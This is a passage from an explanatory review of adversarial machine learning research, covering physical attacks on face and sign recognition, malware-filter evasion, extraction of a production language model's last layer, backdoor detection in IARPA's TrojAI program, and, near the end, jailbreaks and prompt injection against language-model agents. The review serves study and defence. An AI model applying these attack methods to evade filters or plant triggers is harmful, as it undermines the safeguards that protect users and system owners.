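The test conditions favored the attacker. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. Sharif and colleagues didn't check whether other people would find the glasses suspicious. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the same group later reported sturdier, less conspicuous frames.

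They also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, without access to its model. All four impersonation attempts succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. But this test used image files instead of printed glasses, and the service had trained the model on the researchers' ten-person dataset. Avoiding recognition was easier than impersonation, since randomly colored glasses worked immediately on several images.

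### Road signs and moving cameras

Eykholt and colleagues used a similar method to make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit. They looked for a change δ that solves:

minimize λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), l) ]

M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets how strongly to limit the change's size. E averages over images xᵢ of the sign, including real photos from different distances and angles and images with artificial changes in brightness or position. Tᵢ moves the pattern with the sign, so if the sign appears rotated, the pattern does too. To place the mask, the researchers first ran the attack on the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in a few places, and then put stickers there.

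They tested two networks, one trained on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. The first network used a design that came with CleverHans. The table shows how often each network gave the speed limit the attacker had chosen.

| Alteration | Network | Still photos | Video from a moving car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
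| Stickers that look like graffiti | American | 67% | Not tested |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The 80% result represents 12 of 15 still photos, each taken from a different position between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. For the video, the researchers drove toward the sign at up to 20 miles per hour with a phone mounted on the car and classified every tenth frame.

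The researchers had full access to the networks and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With less careful, partly random crops, the success rates for the black and white stickers fell to 70% and 60%, although the networks still misread the sign at least 90% of the time. The attack was on classifiers rather than a self-driving car, which also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene before classifying it.

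Other researchers doubted that such attacks would matter on the road. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that an approaching car sees a sign from many distances, and that an alteration works only at some of them. They printed small stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. At 0.5 meters, the YOLO detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with an iterated attack. At 1.5 meters, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

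That evidence was weaker than the title suggested. At 1.5 meters, the detector already missed most of the unaltered signs, so the attack had few detections to prevent. A one-step attack on a sign classifier also worked better at the longer distance than at the shorter one. Most importantly, Lu and colleagues tested attacks that were not designed to work across distances. They acknowledged this by asking whether anyone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions.

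An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced Expectation over Transformation, the averaging technique that later helped to break randomized defenses. Instead of attacking one view of an object, they attacked the average over many simulated views:

maximize E[ log P(l | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original surface pattern, x′ is the altered one, and t turns a pattern into a picture of the object from a random viewpoint, with random lighting and camera noise. P is the probability that the network gives the chosen label l, and d measures how different the two pictures look.

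They used this method to 3D-print a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labeled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photos taken from many viewpoints. The classifier gave another wrong label in 16 photos and recognized a turtle in two. It also labeled a baseball made the same way "espresso" in 59 of 100 photos. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by Lu and two coauthors from the original objection, reported physical objects that fooled two standard detectors. The changes had to be large, but a moving camera was no longer a general reason to dismiss the attacks.

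*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes altering the camera instead of the object, by putting a dotted, mostly transparent sticker on the lens. The sticker could affect everything the camera sees, but the attacker needs to reach the camera, which may be harder than reaching a road sign.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, carried out in real driving and without access to the system's model. For years afterward, each published test on commercial cars covered only one vehicle model, so it was hard to know how widely the results applied.

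Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether three attacks could hide stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs from four recent car models from popular brands. They chose attacks that had transferred between machine learning models in earlier work, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. None of the three groups behind the attacks had released their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks with help from the original researchers. Research on physical objects still lacked the shared code that made image attacks easy to compare.

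Researchers tried 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and car, running each three times. Only two combinations worked, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and they succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

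Part of the explanation may be that a car can keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If the attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, the sign stays hidden throughout only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Making a false sign appear is much easier, because one success is enough. An attack that works just 10% of the time at each of ten independent moments would succeed at least once 65% of the time.

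Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier hiding attacks using measures that allow for this memory. Some attacks that had scored between 50% and 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on the road. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Poor transfer to an unknown model probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 miles per hour, on sunny afternoons, so their figures don't cover normal traffic. The results do show that neither success nor failure on a research model reliably predicts whether an attack will work on a particular car. One of the two successful attacks had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original paper.

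Researchers are now asking similar questions about robots. Waseda University's main list of papers for August 2026 includes at least five on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. They include *UniTexture*, on surface patterns meant to work across different tasks, and *CertVLA*, on a certified defense against physical attacks. The university also keeps a separate list of papers on the security of vehicles, drones and robots. As with cars, a momentary wrong output matters only if it changes what the robot ends up doing.

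### Malware scanners and spam filters

An attacker who modifies a malicious program doesn't have to account for background or viewing angle, but changing an arbitrary byte can stop the program from running. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the attacker can still use gradients to choose which features to change, as long as they can then build a working program with those features. Attackers usually leave the existing code alone and add material that doesn't affect it.

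Biggio's keynote describes two such attacks. One fooled MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, by adding a small number of padding bytes. The other, which didn't use gradients, inserted pieces of harmless programs into malicious ones, kept the combinations that a detector rated least suspicious, and repeated the process. To the researchers' surprise, the modified programs also got past some of the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. However, those scanners mainly examine the file, while the full product on a user's computer may also monitor what the program does.

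In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber found a similar weakness in Cylance, a commercial antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning. The researchers noticed that the product rated one video game unusually favorably, and that adding text from the game's files to malware could make it look harmless. This is much the same trick as adding "campus" to a spam message.

That year, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers also found a way around Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of messages it processed. Pearce and Landers collected these scores, trained their own copy of the model and used it to learn which words would improve a message's score. John Graham-Cumming had trained an "evil" filter in a similar way 15 years earlier, with less information.

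*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacked a less obvious part of Gmail, the small model that identifies each attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to a scanner for that type. By changing 13 bytes, researchers could make the model misidentify the type of a malware file 90% of the time, which sent the file to the wrong scanner. Google has since deployed a stronger model, against which changing 50 bytes worked only 20% of the time. The attackers had an exact copy of the original model because Google had published it, so the result is partly a warning about reusing a public model in a security product.

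Errors in how components fit together may be common. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) used full access to the code and models to examine systems with millions of users. They found that many vulnerabilities came from the ordinary program logic that combined several models' outputs. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process something it was not designed for, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

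### Copying a model through its public interface

Attackers can also use a service to learn about the model behind it, in an attack called model extraction. Some extraction attacks try to recover the model's parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the parameters of one layer of several commercial language models.

A language model reads a prompt p and computes a list of h internal numbers, g(p). Its last layer turns these into a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary:

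z = W · g(p)

W is a table of parameters with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand. Every vector of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns, so the logits vary much less than the size of the vocabulary suggests.

Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and h = 2, and two prompts produce the logits (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). A third prompt produces (4, 5, 9), which is twice the first answer plus the second. However many more prompts the attacker sends, every answer will be a combination of the first two, which reveals that h is 2. With a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to count how many answers are independent. The same calculation also recovers W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

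Commercial services didn't reveal all the logits, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of different tokens to bring them into the returned list, and reconstructed the full set of logits from many queries.

For less than $20, the researchers extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance and helped confirm the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. Both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

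The attack recovers one layer, which isn't enough to run the model, and it doesn't extend to the others. It matters because it recovered exact parameters of a commercial language model through a feature that the companies had offered for ordinary use. It also gives some idea of a model's size, which companies often keep secret.

An attacker who just wants a model that behaves similarly can train one on the service's answers. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) does this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that search engines use to find similar texts. The answers cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because the attackers could guess which public model it was based on and start from the same one.

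### Do real attackers use these methods?

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, includes the Cylance and Proofpoint cases but classifies them as exercises. In one of the real incidents it lists, beginning in 2018, two people in China got past the face check of a government tax system and collected $77 million through fake invoices. They turned photos of other people into videos and fed these to the system in place of the phone's camera image. The attack required some technical skill but no adversarial perturbation.

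Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence more systematically. They found no cases stemming from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, another public collection. They then got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a few of the others by hand and found tricks known for decades.

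This is good evidence that simple methods still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones. The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss a well-made adversarial example, which would make the detector confidently wrong. It is also hard to tell from a finished page how its creator chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the claim in their title. More than three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to avoid detection.

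The way products work gives attackers good reasons to avoid these methods. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how the early layers of Facebook's spam detection block large-scale activity, such as repeated queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. The decision also comes after a delay and draws on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it. Evtimov, who had helped to develop the road-sign stickers, concluded with colleagues that much simpler attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop.

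But gradients may matter less than the argument suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, instead of calculating which changes should help. This attacker exploits the same weakness in the model but needs more attempts. A company that sees only crude attacks today can't conclude that its model would resist better ones.

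### What practitioners think

In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organizations. According to Ahmed and colleagues, most knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to study or reduce the risk, and one person said the subject "looks futuristic". At a research seminar in 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented a survey of people who build machine-learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues recall that practitioners didn't seem to see most of the research as a problem for them, and that people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

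*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners and compared the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack with how companies use AI. Each kind was possible in at least some companies, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information that outsiders rarely have.

These surveys measure how practitioners see the danger, and companies can't report attacks they never noticed. The surveys are better evidence about access, because practitioners know whether outsiders can query their model or see its training data. A threat model should reflect the access outsiders actually have.

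### What an attack costs

Researchers usually measure the efficiency of a black-box attack by the number of queries it makes. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue that this is the wrong measure for attacks on a system that looks for harmful material, because a query that the system flags may get the attacker's account suspended, while one it accepts as harmless has little consequence.

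A website might close an account after ten flagged images. An attack that sends 1,000 images, of which 500 are flagged, would then use up 50 accounts, while one that sends 4,000 images, of which 50 are flagged, would use up five. The usual measure, the total number of queries, rates the first attack as four times more efficient, although it needs ten times as many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing label-only attacks make many queries that would be flagged. They redesigned several attacks and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the new versions often needed many more queries in total.

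The same reasoning suggests that a service could make attacks much harder by refusing to answer after several suspicious inputs, even if the model itself were no more robust. In the tests by Evtimov and colleagues, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. Evtimov and colleagues also noticed that physical attacks on video tend to work in some frames and fail in others, and suggested treating this inconsistency as a warning sign.

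Query counts also leave out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, both relying only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winner was the last. An attacker who wants to get a page online quickly might reasonably prefer the third-placed team's method.

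Research papers rarely measure how much money or human work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the human work.

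## Publication, funding and policy incentives

Conferences, funders and regulators also influence what researchers work on. Security conferences seem to favor papers on attacks, while the US government funded two large programs that were mainly about defenses and how to test them.

### Counting attacks and defenses

Zhang tried to measure the balance between attack and defense papers by counting those that surveys cite. The main sample came from 16 systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) surveys on AI security and privacy. Zhang classified each cited paper by its main contribution, using its title and the survey's description, and checked the abstract if those left any doubt. The count excludes papers that were neither, such as benchmarks and datasets. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defense paper.

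The ratio varied a lot between conferences:

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers per defense paper |
| --- | --- |
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 |
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |

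Security venues published 189 of the attacks and 90 of the defenses, a difference of 99 papers that accounts for most of the overall surplus of 126 attack papers. AI venues published 332 attacks and 297 defenses, and the remaining papers were preprints or appeared elsewhere. The vision conferences' extreme ratio of exactly 17 attacks per defense probably comes from only 17 attacks and one defense.

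Attack and defense papers appeared in similar numbers until about 2015. A gap opened around 2016, was widest in 2021, and narrowed after 2022. Zhang warns against reading the narrowing as a change in the field. Surveys take time to write and publish, so they miss much of the latest work, a problem called citation lag.

A bigger problem is that the result depends heavily on which surveys are in the sample. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 surveys cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. The survey of black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues supplied 172 of the attack papers and only five of the defense papers. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.10. A survey of certified robustness supplied 162 defense papers and 19 attack papers, and removing that survey instead of Suya's raises the ratio to 1.92.

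The choice of surveys may also explain part of the contrast between security and AI venues. Much of the work on certified defenses appears at AI conferences, so a single survey of that work could add many defenses to the total for AI venues.

Some reviews leave out defenses on purpose. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data, such as loan applications, and excluded papers that were mainly about defense. Their review isn't in Zhang's sample, but adding it to such a count would show a shortage of defenses that the review's own rules had created.

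Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys. In the 15 that allowed a comparison, the ratio of attacks to defenses averaged 2.15 and ranged from about 0.3 to 5.1. Averaging ratios exaggerates the surplus of attacks, though. If one survey cites 40 attacks and 10 defenses and another cites the reverse, the totals are equal, but the ratios, 4 and 0.25, average about 2.1. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, a ratio of 1.68.

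A moderate surplus of attacks therefore seems likely, at least in the work that surveys cite. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how surveys present the field, not everything it produces. The counts also don't measure quality. ICLR has a nearly even ratio of attack to defense papers, but a defense paper counts even if its defense fails. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the 2018 conference and found that seven failed fully or partly.

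### Why an attack may be easier to publish

According to Zhang, attack and defense papers have to prove different kinds of claims. One success under the stated conditions is enough for an attack paper, which claims that a failure exists. A defense paper claims, at least implicitly, that attacks in general will fail. Reviewers expect the defense to work on different models and data, and against attackers who adapt, without making the system much slower or less accurate.

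Research on gradient inversion shows how an attack can be demonstrated in conditions that favor the attacker, while a defense also has to work in realistic ones. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending in updates computed from their own data. A gradient inversion attack tries to reconstruct the data from an update. A survey that Zhang cites found that these attacks are often strongest when the device computes its update from just one example, which is a very favorable case for the attacker.

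New products also give researchers new targets. After OpenAI released its GPT models, researchers published many papers on membership inference against language models, or working out whether a particular text was in the training data. Another survey in Zhang's sample found that many of these papers had weak or flawed tests. Researchers can publish a paper by showing that an old attack works on a new model, while a defense that worked on an earlier model may need retesting.

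Attacks can also cost less to study than defenses. Researchers can extract a neural network from a chip by measuring physical signals such as its power use, in a laboratory with equipment that anyone can buy. Preventing this may require redesigning the hardware, which is far harder for a university group. Defenses can also conflict, because a method that makes a model more robust may weaken its privacy.

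Published papers probably understate how much defensive work goes on, because outsiders can publish an attack on a company's product, but the company has little reason to describe how it fixed the problem. For several kinds of attack, one survey on extracting models from the devices that run them reports being "not aware of industry defense solutions", though Zhang points out that such solutions may exist in secret.

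These explanations are plausible, but Zhang doesn't test them. Most would apply equally to every conference, but four of the leading AI conferences published more defenses than attacks in Zhang's sample. The preferences of security reviewers, or the kinds of papers people choose to send them, must also matter.

### Reviewers and careers

In February 2020, after helping to break thirteen published defenses, Carlini said that there were too few reviewers who knew how to check the tests in papers proposing defenses. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between 50 and 100 of these papers, so by chance a few flawed ones would reach only reviewers who couldn't spot the flaws.

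Even a small risk per paper adds up. If a conference receives 75 flawed defenses and each has a 5% chance of getting past the reviewers, almost four will get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 98%.

The people who build a defense are in the best position to find its flaws, but Carlini argued that they have little reason to look hard. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it is left with a negative result, which conferences rarely publish. Carlini didn't accuse anyone of deliberately testing badly. A good attack takes time to develop, and researchers with limited time tend to spend it on work that might help their paper.

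Reviewers also seemed to want defenses that worked in every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Carlini knew of conferences repeatedly rejecting good papers with narrower claims, such as protection against an attacker with limited access. Carlini thought any paper that claimed strong results in all threat models was basically wrong, which would mean that reviewers were rejecting the claims most likely to be true.

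Zhang says defenses face a stricter standard, while Carlini says broken ones keep getting accepted. Both can be right if reviewers demand sweeping claims but can't check them. Carlini's account is one person's impression of three conferences, but it fits the failure of all thirteen defenses in the project it came from.

A specialist conference can bring together reviewers who know the subject. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in February 2023. Nicolas Papernot, who had led CleverHans with Goodfellow, was one of its founders. Three of the surveys in Zhang's sample come from SaTML. One is the survey by Suya and colleagues, another cites 43 attacks and eight defenses, and the third cites 31 defenses and no attacks, so they reflect their own topics more than the conference's preferences. SaTML also can't help reviewers at other conferences. IEEE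 S&P accepted Sabre, the defense that Carlini broke four times, after SaTML had started.

### Does the field need more defense papers?

Zhang wants the field to reward defense research more, and considers two main objections.

One argument for attack research is that researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Defenses built too early may be weak or give people false confidence, as many defenses that were later broken did. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought. One survey found that some gradient inversion attacks were less of a threat than earlier papers had suggested.

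Zhang replies that researchers have already spent years studying some kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction, so another attack paper on these may be worth less than a better defense. Zhang adds that the gap grew as the field matured, whereas it should have shrunk if attack research were just an early stage. The second argument is weaker because citation lag hides what happened after 2022.

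The other objection is that researchers have already published enough defenses and the difficulty is using them. A defense may slow a product down, cost too much or require new hardware. If these are the main obstacles, engineering work on existing defenses will do more good than another paper. The slow adoption of certified defenses fits this view.

Zhang partly accepts this and broadens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they have learned. But Zhang still wants more public research, because defenses that stay inside companies don't add to what everyone else knows. The paper doesn't cover how conferences or funders should change their incentives.

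### Public money: CleverHans and GARD

The field received public money early. The report on the CleverHans library by Papernot and colleagues acknowledges support from the US Army Research Laboratory, through an agreement on cybersecurity research, and a Google fellowship for Papernot. The army helped pay for CleverHans, which mostly contained attacks, although the library's stated purpose was to help people build and test more robust models.

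The first of the two large programs, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), was explicitly about defense. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, set it up in 2019. In a budget document, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), DARPA justified the program on the grounds that attacks on machine learning had become "sophisticated and varied", while work on defenses had not kept up. Zhang made much the same complaint seven years later.

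When DARPA (2019) announced the program, it gave what it called a commonly cited example, in which altering a stop sign made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. DARPA said that in a real attack like this, the car would accelerate through the stop sign. The example closely resembles the sticker experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, which didn't involve a self-driving car. That demonstration helped make the case for funding before anyone knew how well it would work outside the laboratory. Similar attacks mostly failed when Wang and colleagues later tried them on commercial cars.

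The budget document lists $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal year 2019 and a request for $17.2 million for 2020. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the program was ending. These figures cover only three of the program's six budget years, and two are requests, so their sum is not the program's total cost.

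DARPA funded companies as well as universities. Intel led a four-year, multimillion-dollar GARD project with Georgia Tech. DARPA also gave the University of Maryland $3.1 million to develop safeguards against deception attacks, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers*, an announcement by UMIACS, the university's computing institute.

DARPA thought that existing defenses were too narrow and the usual tests too simple. DARPA's *GARD*, the program's web page, says that common measures of robustness "may not be relevant to security". It wanted defenses that worked against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios. DARPA (2021) describes the tools that came out of this effort:

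- Armory, a testbed that runs defenses against known attacks in set scenarios and lets users change the scenarios.
- Further development of ART, IBM's attack library, which Armory uses for its attacks.
- APRICOT, a set of images for testing attacks on object detectors that use printed patches in real scenes.
- A collection of deliberately flawed defenses from Google, which researchers can practice breaking.

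The flawed defenses appear to be the exercises that AutoAdvExBench later gave to AI agents. These exercises address one of Carlini's complaints, that too few people knew how to test a defense properly.

IBM released ART before GARD began, and DARPA wanted to turn it into a "definitive standard". DARPA's support may help explain why ART stayed in active development after work on CleverHans slowed. It can't be the only reason, since ART was still getting new releases two years after GARD's funding ended.

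The clearest result of DARPA's GARD program, which was meant to produce defenses, was better tools for testing them. It is harder to tell whether the program produced better defenses. DefenseScoop reported that Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said at a 2024 event that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses, some with Google researchers, and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools. DARPA's page on the program lists software and data but gives no figures for how much more robust any model became.

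### TrojAI's search for hidden triggers

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, ran the other large program, TrojAI, which addressed a different problem. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might read stop signs correctly but mistake one with a yellow sticky note on it for a yield sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that many organizations use models that someone else trained and never see the training data. TrojAI therefore looked for ways to check a finished model for trojans.

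IARPA invited proposals in May 2019 for a program on finding trojans in machine learning models, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to cover removing them as well. The organizers trained many models, some clean and some with trojans. Research teams submitted software that estimated whether a model had a trojan, and evaluators ran it on models the teams had never seen. According to IARPA, the results went on a public leaderboard.

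Weight analysis and trigger inversion worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the bad behavior. It needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the program.

Trigger inversion also found triggers that nobody had planted. A clean model may learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit it much like a trojan. These natural weaknesses caused many false alarms. Removing a trojan without damaging the model remained an unsolved problem, because defenders couldn't be sure they had removed all of it.

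The tests' rules affected how well the detectors scored. In one round on language models, the organizers included a model with trojans only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Some did much worse, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker might well accept a trigger that works only some of the time if it makes the trojan harder to find.

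Detectors also tended to overfit to a particular round and often needed a lot of work to handle another kind of data. As in research on adversarial examples, people got good at the specific test they were working on.

TrojAI's program manager, Kristopher Reese, claimed that the program had a "massive scientific impact", according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The teams and evaluators had produced a little over 150 publications, and outsiders such as the Alan Turing Institute had used the program's data. Reese has an interest in saying so, but the final report, which Reese co-wrote, is more modest and says that the organizers had hoped for more involvement from other researchers.

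The program also struggled to keep up with AI. It started with image classifiers and took up large language models only after Meta released one with public parameters in 2023. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the subjects it left for others. They call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible text triggers for the older detection methods to search.

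### How NIST and the EU AI Act define the problem

Reese told SIGNAL Media that some organization should test AI models the way Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical products. That organization and others in the field would first need to agree on what counts as an attack. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helped run TrojAI's tests, published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025.

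The taxonomy sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. For systems that predict or classify, the main groups are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative systems, they are attacks on the data and model supply chain, attacks through the user's own prompts, and indirect prompt injection, where the attack comes through other material the system reads.

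Three of the attacker goals in NIST's taxonomy correspond to integrity, availability and confidentiality, categories that researchers had used for years. The fourth, misuse, applies to generative systems and means getting around the owner's limits on how a model is used. This makes a jailbreak an attack even though the model may produce exactly what the user asked for. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and doesn't set a required level of robustness.

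The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Unlike in the research literature, robustness in the Act mainly means coping with errors and faults, and protection against deliberate attacks comes under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

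The Act therefore covers much more than small changes to images. It doesn't mention norms or perturbation budgets, or specify how robust a system must be. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, so the people who write them will have to decide which of the field's many tests a company should run.

Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Article 15 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Because the standards were not ready, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay this to no later than December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

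## The move to language models and agents

A chatbot answers questions, writes code and drafts letters, and its developer wants it to do all of that without helping anyone build a bomb. Researchers who moved from image classifiers to these general-purpose models kept much of the older vocabulary, but they no longer had a single task, a perturbation budget or a correct label to check answers against.

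Researchers mostly study two attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads for the user, who is usually the victim. The danger is greatest with agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email account or a payment system. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes prompt injection to the fact that language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text and have no formal way to tell them apart.

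### An image attack and a jailbreak compared

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. The table compares a typical image attack with a jailbreak, mostly using their points.

| | Attack on an image classifier | Jailbreak of a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | The model gives a wrong label. | The model gives a response that someone judges harmful. |
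| Limit on the attacker | Each pixel may change by at most a set amount, such as 8/255. | None. The attacker can write any text of any length. |
| Search | The attacker follows the gradient in small steps. | Nothing lies between two words, so gradients give only rough hints. |
| Best attacker | An algorithm | Often a human expert |
| Possible cost of a defense | Lower accuracy on unaltered images | Less useful answers across an open-ended range of tasks |
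| Repeating the test | Researchers can use the same fixed model. | A company may have changed the model or its filters without notice. |

Attacks on image classifiers need a limit on how much the image can change, because a large enough change also alters the correct label. Attacks on language models have no such built-in limit on the prompt, because instructions for building a bomb are unwanted whatever the user typed. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes at which to compare defenses. They also have no rule for excluding trivial successes, such as a model repeating a harmful passage when asked to, which reveals nothing about the model's weaknesses.

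Harm has no formal definition either. Rando and colleagues point out that even people have trouble judging it, since someone without expertise can't tell whether a set of bomb instructions would work.

Some researchers allow the attacker even more freedom and try to build models that stay safe when an attacker retrains them. This goal would make no sense for an image classifier, because an attacker who could retrain it could teach it wrong labels.

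Older problems besides evasion have also become harder. To test membership inference, researchers need to know which texts were in the training data and which weren't. But a language model may be able to describe the plot of a Harry Potter novel after training only on reviews, so a correct description doesn't show that the novel itself was in the data. To measure the effect of poisoned data, researchers would ideally train the same model with and without it, but one training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

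### Gradient search on text

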